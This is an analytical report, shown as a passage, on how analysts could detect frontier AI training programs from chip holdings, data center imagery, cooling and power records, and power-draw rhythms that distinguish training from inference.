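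Having restricted chips is generally a weak sign of a frontier program, because many Chinese institutions have some. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, draws on Chinese government procurement documents from July 2025 to January 2026. The documents show universities and research institutions in at least six cities buying restricted American AI hardware, often in large orders that cover many other products. A university laboratory may want eight restricted chips simply because they are fast.

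### Why enough chips do not prove a program

Suppose all 20 real programs in the pool of 10,000 have at least 32,000 H100-equivalents, and 60 ordinary organisations do too. Having that many chips then has a likelihood ratio of about 166, far higher than any of the business signs. But only 20 of the 80 organisations that meet this threshold run frontier programs, a precision of 25 percent.

The figure of 60 lookalikes is a guess, but the world's chip supply sets an upper limit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most computing used less than half of them. If about 9 million were running elsewhere, at most 280 or so organisations could each have had 32,000. That many lookalikes would make the precision about 7 percent, but the true number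 must be far smaller, because a few very large companies own most of the chips.

Even the leading developers use much of their computing capacity to serve customers. OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI. Most of the R&D half went to work other than the runs that produce finished models. Epoch AI found this for OpenAI, and its *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* later found the same for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. Three companies are a small sample. But a 10^26 run would occupy less than 2 percent of OpenAI's fleet for 90 days, so an analyst who knew the fleet's exact size would learn almost nothing about whether such a run was under way.

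Large technology companies also use AI chips for work unrelated to frontier models. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see, now often use the same kind of neural network as chatbots. According to third-party estimates that Epoch AI cites, Meta divided its computing about evenly between recommenders and frontier AI in mid-2025. Some recommender work is large-scale training, so an analyst could correctly identify a cluster as training a big model and still be wrong to flag it as a frontier AI program.

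When chips are rented, their owner and the developer using them are different organizations. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had built for its own models. Flagging the site as part of a frontier AI program would have been correct both before and after the deal, but a record that still named xAI as the developer would be out of date.

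Resale makes the recorded buyer an even worse guide to where chips end up. Fortune (2026) reports that US prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of routing $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the servers would hold about 60,000 chips. If the allegation is true, an analyst who trusted the sales records would have looked for a large AI effort in the wrong country.

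Sales records also don't always show whether the buyer wants hardware or computing time. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes documents from Megaspeed, a supplier that Washington blacklisted in November 2026. They include a $1.52 billion order from a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer than the H100. The systems are priced at about $3.5 million each, so they are probably full racks of 72 chips, which would make roughly 32,000 chips in all.

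The order alone would therefore be more than enough for a 10^26 run in 90 days. It amended an agreement that lets customers use processors in overseas data centers without buying them. The documents don't identify the final users or show that any hardware went to China. Even a confirmed link to Alibaba wouldn't show what the processors were for, because Alibaba develops the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business. The company disputes the blacklisting of its subsidiary and says it has never diverted chips in violation of US rules.

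Chip counts based on sales include some chips that their buyers aren't running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch estimates that only 12 to 16 million were operating, depending on how long installation takes. The rest, between a fifth and two-fifths of the total, may have been in warehouses, at server assemblers or in unfinished data centers.

Announced purchases are even weaker evidence. In October 2026 the Chinese financial-software company Tansun announced a deal involving 20,000 Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 chips, and its shares rose 12 percent. The announcement gave no further details. Yicai Global's *Tansun Surges on News of Deal to Purchase 20,000 Nvidia GPUs* quotes an employee as saying that the company still had to confirm whether the deal met disclosure requirements. The chip count doesn't establish that the deal is for a frontier cluster,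 because Nvidia sells its RTX PRO line mainly for professional graphics, and 20,000 of these cards can't be compared with the 32,000 H100s in the calculation without converting them to H100 equivalents.

### Who owns the world's AI chips?

If analysts knew where every chip was, they could apply the chip test to everyone. Epoch AI's estimates are the best public attempt to locate them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) used these estimates to report that researchers could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The 20.2 million total matches Epoch's estimate of H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, so both figures probably measure computing power rather than the number of physical chips.

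According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024, and Google alone owns about a quarter. The table combines the five companies' share with Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown. The last column divides each group's holdings by the 32,000 chips needed for a 10^26 run in 90 days.

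| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Number of 10^26 runs possible at once |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest US cloud and internet companies | 14.3 million | about 450 |
| Other named companies | 1.4 million | about 40 |
| Chinese customers, as a group | 1.1 million | about 35 |
| All other owners | 3.4 million | about 105 |

Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace much of the last two rows too, which would leave about a million chips untraced. That is 5 percent of the world's supply but enough for about 30 simultaneous runs at the American threshold. Tracing 95 percent of the chips therefore wouldn't rule out a hidden program, although it would limit how large one could be.

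The estimates describe the end of 2025, and the stock has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If buyers added about 4 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 and sales kept growing at that rate, the total would have reached nearly 40 million by the end of September 2026. Epoch has also matched more of the supply to buildings. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, its data center catalogue covered 44 percent of global AI computing in September 2026, up from the 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten cited. Epoch does not appear to have published a newer breakdown by owner.

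The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, which has significant uncertainty, that more than 100,000 of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Epoch doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap with the American companies, because that would take millions of chips. That is a reasonable judgment about national totals, but a single hidden program needs far fewer chips. If most of the 100,000 were H100s and one organisation had gathered a third of them, it could have trained a model using 10^26 operations.

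A data center much smaller than the largest American ones can still be large enough to train a frontier model. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. An earlier record-holder, the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 has at least that many, Horinger has at least 49,000. In theory, it could train a model past the American threshold in about two months, although Huawei's chips may fall further short of their rated speed than Nvidia's do.

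### Planned chips in Xinjiang

In July 2025 Bloomberg News reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 advanced Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers, most of them in the western region of Xinjiang. The reporters had reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings. The chips included the H100 and H200, which the companies couldn't legally buy without an American licence.

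The documents showed what the companies intended to build, but not whether anyone had obtained the chips. A company applying for local approval also has reasons to overstate its plans. American officials whom Bloomberg consulted doubted that so many restricted chips were in the country, and two former officials estimated that all of China had about 25,000.

The plan was more than four times as large as the officials' estimate of what existed. Grunewald and Fist's figure for smuggling in 2024 alone is much closer to the plan. An analyst can't average these numbers, because the plan describes intentions and the other two figures are estimates of deliveries.

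Even the lowest figure, 25,000 chips, doesn't rule out a frontier run. If they were all H100s, one developer with all of them in one place could complete a 10^26 run in about 116 days. How concentrated the chips are matters more than the national total. The planned 115,000 chips, if spread evenly across three dozen sites, would give each site about 3,200, just enough for a run at the European threshold. If they were scattered among universities, resellers and small cloud companies, they could not support a large run unless someone linked them.

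A later case shows how records can prove that equipment exists. *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which The Straits Times carried in November 2026, describes another Bloomberg investigation, this one of a data center in Shanghai. A company had offered a rack of Nvidia's GB300 equipment as collateral for a loan, and the filing included a serial number. Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and matched it to a GB300 rack made by the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte. A second firm's loan documents described a server with a similar type of chip at the same site.

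This is far better evidence than a tender, but it covers only the 72 chips in the rack. Even if each were equivalent to five H100s, together they would make up about 1 percent of what a 10^26 run needs. Local media had described the site as designed for up to 800,000 servers. An analyst could be confident that restricted chips had reached Shanghai, but would know almost nothing about whether the site held enough of them for frontier training.

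### How many chips does DeepSeek have?

In its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips but about the same peak speed. At 40 percent utilisation, that many hours would produce about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold.

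In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. The estimate included about 10,000 H100s, about 10,000 H800s, and orders for many H20s, a much slower model for the Chinese market. Other commentators, including Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. The table shows what would be possible under each of the three claims. It treats the remaining 30,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate as H20s, each worth about 15 percent of an H100.

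| Claim | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's disclosure for V3 | 2,048 | 141 days | almost 4 years |
| SemiAnalysis's mix of chips | about 24,500 | 12 days | 118 days |
| 50,000 H100s | 50,000 | 6 days | 58 days |

*Time needed at 40 percent utilisation if every chip worked on one run.*

The highest claim is about 24 times the lowest, but much of the gap comes from counting different things. DeepSeek gave the size of the cluster for V3's final run, and its report excluded the cost of earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, an outside source, estimated all the chips that two related companies could use, including those for trading and for serving customers. Both figures could be right, though neither is an inventory. Converting SemiAnalysis's figure to H100-equivalents halves it, which leaves a twelvefold gap.

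Later reports suggest that DeepSeek's fleet changed again. In December 2025 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips were first installed in data centers in countries where Nvidia could legally sell them, passed inspection there, and were then shipped to China in pieces. If the account is accurate, an inspector could have counted the chips correctly on the day of the visit without finding out that they would be used in China. Bloomberg's summary gave no number of chips to use in the calculation.

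The 40 percent utilisation assumed in the calculation can change too. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that the chairman of the US House committee on China wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance, citing documents the committee had obtained from Nvidia. Engineers who know a chip well can get more work out of it. If DeepSeek's 2,048 chips ran at 60 percent of their peak, they could complete a 10^25 run in 94 days instead of 141. No plausible utilisation would get them to 10^26 within a year, so DeepSeek's disclosure rules out V3 being above the American threshold, but it doesn't rule out a larger run by DeepSeek on other chips.

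## Can power use and heat identify an AI data center?

An organisation can keep its chip purchases private, but it will struggle to hide a building where thousands of chips run. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site that supports a 10^26 run needs equipment to bring in about 42 megawatts and remove the same amount of heat, and outsiders can see that equipment. From good images, an analyst can recognise a large data center and estimate its power, usually to within a factor of 1.4. Finding the building without a tip or telling it apart from a Bitcoin mine is much harder.

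### What shows from outside

According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI compiles its catalogue of AI data centers by looking for three features that, in combination, separate these buildings from warehouses and factories: cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, which connects the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the same features in more detail, with examples from several countries. A data center's main hall is usually the largest building in the area, with a flat, pale roof. A building of that size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

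Most commercial buildings use far less electricity at night, but an AI data center's load barely changes, which a utility can see in its records. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking thermal images for similarly small changes, because chips that run and are cooled constantly may keep a building within a narrow temperature range all day.

| Sign | What the analyst sees | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|
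| Cooling equipment | Rows of boxes or towers with fans on top | Hospitals, hotels, factories, Bitcoin mines |
| Backup generators | Rows of plain boxes beside the hall, without fans | Hospitals, telephone exchanges, ordinary data centers |
| Substation | A grey lot with transformers and metal frames | Factories, or a neighbour's supply |
| Steady load | Electricity use that barely varies over the day | Smelters, paper mills, cold stores, Bitcoin mines |
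| Steady heat | A similar temperature by day and by night | Any plant that runs around the clock |

None of these signs is unique to AI. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can be used to tell an AI data center from an ordinary one, and think it may be hard even to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. They think cooling is the most likely way to do it. Epoch's analysts are more confident, but they usually already know from a news report or an announcement that a company is building an AI data center in the area.

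The appearance of each feature also varies. Substations in China and in hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates are often inside rectangular buildings. Some data centers keep their chillers (refrigeration units that cool the water or air in the halls) indoors. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an analyst needs images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less to make out most of the equipment, and even finer images to see the small fans on air-cooled chillers.

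### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch finds candidate sites through company announcements, news, social media and other databases, then confirms their locations with overhead images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in an Ohio business park, they also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites.

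Once they have the site, they count the cooling units and estimate the capacity of each from the type of unit, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The relationships come from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Two formulas then lead from the roof to the chips inside:

power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = power for computing ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networking)

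The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The standard conversion from the water flow listed in a permit gives about 212 megawatts. For the second formula, suppose a site has 100 megawatts for computing and each chip draws one kilowatt. With the overhead of 1.74 that Epoch uses for many servers, the site could run about 57,000 chips.

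Few estimates are as close as the one for Omaha. Judging by product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Where Epoch could check its predictions against another figure, such as a known number of chips, they fell between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. This is a weak test because Epoch had tuned the model partly on those same cases. More broadly, Epoch estimates that 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it puts at 100 megawatts probably has between 71 and 140.

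Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can produce a much larger error. Epoch first identified the equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as cooling towers, which gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. The analysts caught the mistake because the estimate was implausible for a building of that size, but a similar mistake at a smaller site might give a believable number.

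Estimating computing from power adds further uncertainty, because newer chips do much more work per watt. Epoch usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put Google's Omaha campus at 237 megawatts and 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, and projected 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise 1.7-fold and computing 4.5-fold. An analyst who measured the power correctly in 2028 but assumed the 2026 mix of chips would underestimate the computing by a factor of 2.7, a bigger error than Epoch expects from counting fans.

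Air quality permits provide a partial check on a data center's power capacity. American data centers normally need one because their diesel generators pollute, and the permit lists the number and capacity of those generators. Operators often install enough to run the whole site in a power cut, although the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI are developing, Epoch estimated power from six sources, including substations, cooling units and gas turbines. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

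### Is the building finished, and is it running?

An analyst who trusts press releases can flag a data center that doesn't exist yet. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements about a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with satellite images. In October 2024 its developer, Khazna, said that construction had begun, and images from that week showed the same. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from less than three weeks earlier showed that builders had not finished laying the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the first phase to December 2026.

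The Federation's other case is Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee. Images show three substations there. The local utility had published capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts for two of them. The third was about as large as the 150-megawatt one, which suggested another 150 megawatts, and the utility later announced figures close to that. Permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken in 2025 showed 35. The same images would have been little use for measuring the site precisely. The Federation reports that Epoch's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300.

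Both sites were already publicly known. The Federation considers satellite images well suited to tracking construction but not to finding unknown data centers, because even very large ones can look too generic. After construction ends, little changes on the ground except the number of parked cars.

Heat and movement are better evidence that a site is running. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* judges that one building was operating because its cooling tower fans left coloured smears in the satellite image, which stationary fans don't do. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50-megawatt unit at a campus in Vineland. SynMax, which sells monitoring data, flew a thermal drone over the unit in March 2026. The cooling equipment was fully installed and the reported start date was October 2025, but the company concluded that the unit wasn't operating. Someone relying on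 the satellite image and the announced date would have counted its 50 megawatts as in use.

Satellites can now also take thermal images, though these are less sharp. The Federation notes that HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, can show details down to 3.5 metres. At that resolution, an analyst could see that a chiller yard was warm, but the fans would be too small to count.

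### How many buildings must the analyst rule out?

The number of buildings with a similar load grows quickly as the facility shrinks. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes, using counts of data centers from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| Facility | Steady load | Data centers worldwide | Other users with a similar load | Visible cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | 335–1,325 above this size | Bitcoin mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, the largest hospitals and campuses | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
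| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Air-cooled chillers |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 above this size | Millions of ordinary commercial customers in the United States alone | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

The range in the top row is a 70 percent confidence interval, and Pilz and Heim thought it was probably too low because their data missed many company-owned and Chinese sites. Developers have also built many more data centers since 2023. The 451 Research database, which Bordelon describes in a Princeton University Library guide, listed more than 13,000 data centers in 2026. That total includes cryptocurrency sites, so a list of candidates taken from the database would include some sites that only resemble AI data centers.

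Suppose that the 20 frontier programs in the earlier example each train at two sites. Those 40 sites would be between 3 and 12 percent of the data centers above 10 megawatts, and a smaller share if smelters and mines were counted too. So even if an analyst proves that a 10-megawatt building is a data center, the chance that it hosts frontier training is still low. At 0.1 megawatts, the chance is far lower.

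Cooling towers look promising for narrowing down candidate buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a 10-megawatt AI facility fits into about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of the rest. If every 10-megawatt AI site had cooling towers, seeing one at a building in the smaller group would multiply the odds that it is such a site by about 33, compared with only 2.3 for a building in the larger group.

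Cooling towers are a weaker sign of an AI data center in practice than they sound. Three percent of a million smaller buildings is 30,000 buildings with towers, although most have small rooftop units instead of the tall ground-level arrays that Koopmanschap and Barten have in mind. The survey behind the percentages covers only commercial buildings, so it leaves out factories, many of which also need towers. A search for towers would also miss AI data centers that have none, such as Stargate Abilene, one of the best-known AI sites in the world, which uses air-cooled chillers.

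### Can software search for data centers?

Epoch's analysts found the Amazon buildings in Mississippi because they knew which county to search, which left only a handful of large construction sites to check. Searching a whole country would be much more expensive. According to the Federation of American Scientists, commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging an area the size of Iceland once would cost about $1.5 million, not including the work of examining the images.

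In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier that sorts satellite images into data centers and other buildings. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten rely on his results for their claim that satellites can reliably find facilities of that size. The classifier missed all four smaller data centers, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts and included a small university cluster.

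The 10-megawatt floor is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it comes from a single analysis and that more effort might find smaller sites. They tested no facility between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so their results don't show where detection starts to fail. A 90-day run at the European threshold falls in that gap, since it needs about 4 megawatts. A 10^26 run spread over a year also comes close to the floor, and better chips will reduce the power it needs. At the ratio of power to computing that Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, a year-long 10^26 run would need only about 3.5 megawatts.

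Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the classifier's false-positive rate, which matters more in a wide search than the share of data centers it finds. A search for solar panels gives some idea of what to expect. *Monitoring Spatial Sustainable Development* (2020) tested software on 10,000 aerial image tiles from western Germany, with panels as rare as they are in reality. It flagged 142 tiles correctly and 2,277 wrongly, a precision of about 6 percent. The false-positive rate was 41 percent in densely built Bonn and 4 percent in the less dense area around Düren. The software also found 88 percent of the real panels in Bonn, compared with 41 percent around Düren. A data center classifier that works well around isolated sites in Texas might likewise raise many more false alarms in an industrial suburb.

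Developers can reduce such errors if they know the lookalikes in advance. *Scalable Methods for Brick Kiln Detection and Compliance Monitoring from Satellite Imagery* (2024) describes a program that searched for brick kilns in India and sometimes mistook power plants for kilns, probably because both have chimneys. It labelled 33 of 4,738 power plant images as kilns. After further training on other, correctly labelled images of power plants, it made one such mistake.

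The table applies these measured rates to a search of a million buildings, of which 1,000 are large data centers. The rates come from different problems, so they are only a guide to the range. The kiln rates apply to only one kind of lookalike, and the retrained program could misclassify a new kind as easily as the old one misclassified power plants.

| False-positive rate taken from | Rate | Buildings wrongly flagged | Precision if all 1,000 data centers are found |
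|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, both areas | 23% | about 232,000 | 0.4% |
| Solar panels, Düren area | 3.8% | about 38,000 | 2.6% |
| Kilns, before training on power plants | 0.7% | about 7,000 | 13% |
| Kilns, after training on power plants | 0.02% | about 210 | 83% |

Precision here is the share of flagged sites that are data centers, so even in the bottom row, an analyst looking for frontier programs would have to sort through 1,000 correctly identified data centers.

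General-purpose image models are not yet close to the bottom row. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested several models trained on satellite and other images, adding only a simple final layer trained to sort images into ten classes of infrastructure. It measured F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a model finds most examples of a class and raises few false alarms. For data centers, the models scored between 0.33 and 0.51, compared with 0.29 for a baseline that used random features. For transmission substations, one of the signs an analyst would most like software to find, the best score was 0.20. A model trained specifically on data centers might do much better, as Clymer's results suggest. The Federation of American Scientists still considers automated detection mostly conceptual, partly because it would need many labelled images.

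### Bitcoin mines and other heavy users

Bitcoin mines are the facilities that most resemble AI data centers. They are buildings full of specialised chips that perform simple calculations around the clock to earn cryptocurrency, and they also need a large grid connection and a lot of cooling. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. The largest could draw up to 500 megawatts, and the average was 75, which is more than a training run of 10^26 operations needs to finish in 90 days.

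Thermal images don't reliably distinguish AI data centers from Bitcoin mines. SatVu (2025) published a thermal image of a Bitcoin miner's flagship site in Rockdale, Texas, to advertise how well its satellites can show activity inside a data center. The image shows cooling systems, substations and other equipment under heavy load, which an analyst would also expect to see at an AI site.

Backup generators may help distinguish an AI data center from a cryptocurrency mine. A mine loses only some income when the power fails, so it has little reason to buy expensive backup, while a company serving customers from its chips has more to lose. But a developer that uses a site only for training can save its progress and restart after an interruption, so it could also do without full backup. Epoch has noted that backup at the largest AI sites is already shrinking relative to their peak power, so this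 sign may become less useful for the sites that analysts care about most.

The simplest remedy is to exclude known Bitcoin mines, since many belong to public companies and the government has counted them. This fails when an owner changes how a site is used. TeraWulf began mining Bitcoin at Lake Mariner in western New York in 2022, and later added halls for AI computing that it leased to tenants including the cloud company Fluidstack. An analyst who had excluded the site as a mine would have missed the change. Measuring the whole site's electricity use, without separate meters for the mining and AI halls, would not reveal how much of the load was AI.

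Other heavy users are easier to recognise individually, but there are many of them. A smelter has furnaces and heaps of raw material, and a paper mill usually has a yard full of timber. Chip factories are harder to recognise because they are large, clean-looking buildings with extensive cooling, steady loads and big substations. Large hospitals and universities run their own cooling plants and often host a small computing cluster. A utility that screened its customers for steady loads above 10 megawatts would find all of these, but it could not tell from the load alone which ones were running AI.

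Police have made this kind of mistake with a much smaller building. In May 2021, West Midlands Police in England raided an industrial unit in Sandwell that they suspected was a cannabis farm. They had heard that many people visited it during the day, had seen ventilation ducts and wiring, and had detected a lot of heat with a drone. All of that fits a cannabis farm, which needs powerful lamps, but inside they found about 100 machines mining Bitcoin on stolen electricity. The officers were right about the heat and right that something illegal was going on, but wrong about what was producing the heat. They discovered their mistake within minutes because they had a warrant to enter, whereas an analyst watching a foreign data center by satellite may never discover a similar one.

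The Sandwell case also illustrates why Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using power records and images together. The miners had bypassed the electricity supply, so billing records would have understated their use, but a drone detected the heat. Electricity records may also reveal a building that looks ordinary from above. The two methods fail for different reasons, but with either one it is about equally easy to confuse an AI data center with a mine.

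### What the method misses

Amazon's standard data center halls have no obvious cooling fans outside, according to Epoch, but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, which Amazon designs for AI. An analyst who required visible fans would therefore wrongly rule out one of the largest owners of AI chips. Epoch's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings, though Epoch expects their design to become less practical as chips generate more heat in the same space.

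Epoch AI reported that its catalogue covered 75 sites in August 2026, up from a little over a dozen when it started in November 2025. The catalogue's estimated share of the world's AI computing rose from 44 percent in September to 46 percent by 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. The remainder probably includes many sites below 100 megawatts, which get less press coverage and which Epoch gives lower priority. A 50-megawatt site could still complete a 10^26 run in under 90 days.

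A developer that wants to hide can also build underground or generate its own electricity, which keeps the load out of the utility's records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that chillers are hard to hide at large sites because the equipment would overheat without them. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that concealment is difficult at 100,000 H100-equivalents, but don't think anyone can rule out hidden facilities with between 10,000 and 100,000. Vibration and noise sensors can help confirm a suspected underground site, but they only work from close by, so they can't be used to search a country. Spreading training across many small sites would make detection harder still, because each building could stay below the size that satellites reliably detect.

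Baker and colleagues would use satellite and infrared images mainly to choose which sites to inspect. They would also check public statements and private records from data center equipment suppliers, since a building needs many specialised components besides chips. An order for chillers or transformers can reveal a project before there is anything to photograph. But mines and chip factories also buy chillers and transformers, so an order is as ambiguous as the finished building.

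### Who is using the building?

Even if an analyst correctly identifies a building as an AI data center with plenty of power and running chips, it may have nothing to do with a frontier program. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more neighbouring buildings with a shared owner or operator that run AI hardware, and notes that companies may use them to experiment on, train or deploy models.

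Images can't establish who is using a data center. A permit often names the facility's owner, but a second company may own the chips and a third, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, may use them. These companies often keep the arrangement for a particular site secret. Epoch's record for Google Omaha gives the location, the cooling, the owner of the chips and the likely chip types, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. The campus has enough computing power for about six training runs of 10^26 operations each at once, but all 199,000 of its H100-equivalents could instead be serving Google's products and cloud customers, and the cooling towers would look the same.

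## Can power readings tell training from other computing?

Second-to-second changes in a site's power draw might show what its chips are doing, though its total electricity use doesn't. When thousands of chips train a model, they work and pause in step about once a second, and the building's power draw rises and falls with them. Chips that answer customers' questions aren't synchronized in this way. A fast power meter could therefore help settle whether a large AI site is training a model, which cooling towers and chip orders don't show.

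Researchers published four tests of this idea in 2026, each with a headline result of 96 percent or higher. None measured the power draw of a whole data center. Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when a detector runs all day.

### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, each chip works on its own share of the data. It makes predictions, compares them with the right answers and calculates how the model's weights should change, all of which takes a lot of power. The chips then combine their results over the network so that they all continue with the same updated weights. Their power draw falls while they wait for each other and rises again when the next round begins.

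*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) takes its figures for this cycle from Ko and Zhu's model of AI's effects on the electricity grid. In that model, a round usually lasts between two-thirds of a second and two seconds. Computing fills 55 to 80 percent of the round, and power falls by about 30 percent while the chips exchange results. The 32,000 H100s needed for a 10^26 run draw up to 22 megawatts, so a 30 percent drop would be almost 7 megawatts and would occur about once a second. Data center and grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

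Inference doesn't produce this regular power pattern because requests arrive at different times and differ in length. The serving software can add new requests to the batch and remove finished ones at every step, so the workload keeps changing. Power use still fluctuates, with short bursts when chips read new prompts, but not at a steady rate.

The rhythm in power draw comes from many chips waiting for each other. On a single A100, an older Nvidia chip drawing about 370 watts, the rhythm changed the draw by only a few watts. The rhythm also changes speed during a run. Every round waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating processor or a congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours.

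### A meter for the whole site

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a large AI data center, so they simulated them. At each simulated site, one large job accounts for 90 percent of the peak power of the AI work, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs use the rest. The large job is either training or inference, and the detector classifies it using five minutes of meter readings.

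The detector cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then searches for a strong rhythm that continues from frame to frame and changes speed only gradually. The technique, called Viterbi tracking, comes from sonar, and physicists also use it to search for gravitational waves.

The researchers set the alarm threshold so that about 1 percent of the inference recordings crossed it. The detector found every training run whose rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96 percent of those with the largest drift. A simpler test, which looked for a peak at one fixed frequency, found 98 percent of the steady runs but only 23 percent of those whose rhythm drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

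The true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.5 percent, rather than 1 percent, because each test used 200 recordings of each kind and at most two of the inference recordings passed the threshold. The researchers also wrote the model of inference themselves, because Ko and Zhu's work doesn't include one. They based it on published descriptions of serving systems and deliberately made it noisy, but they haven't compared it with measurements. If real inference is more regular than the simulation, there will be more false alarms.

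The meter can be fairly simple. It needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent. Hourly utility records would therefore show that a site's load is steady, but not whether it has a rhythm.

### Sensors on single chips

A sensor on the chip's own power supply can pick up a different sign of training, a brief dip in the processor's current. The dip occurs during the optimizer update, when the chip writes the newly calculated weights to memory. The speed of the memory probably limits this step, which leaves the processor less busy. Inference never changes the weights, so it has no such dip.

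For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available language models and 25 non-AI tasks, such as sorting and matrix multiplication. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training. Their classifier first separates AI work from other computing, then training from inference.

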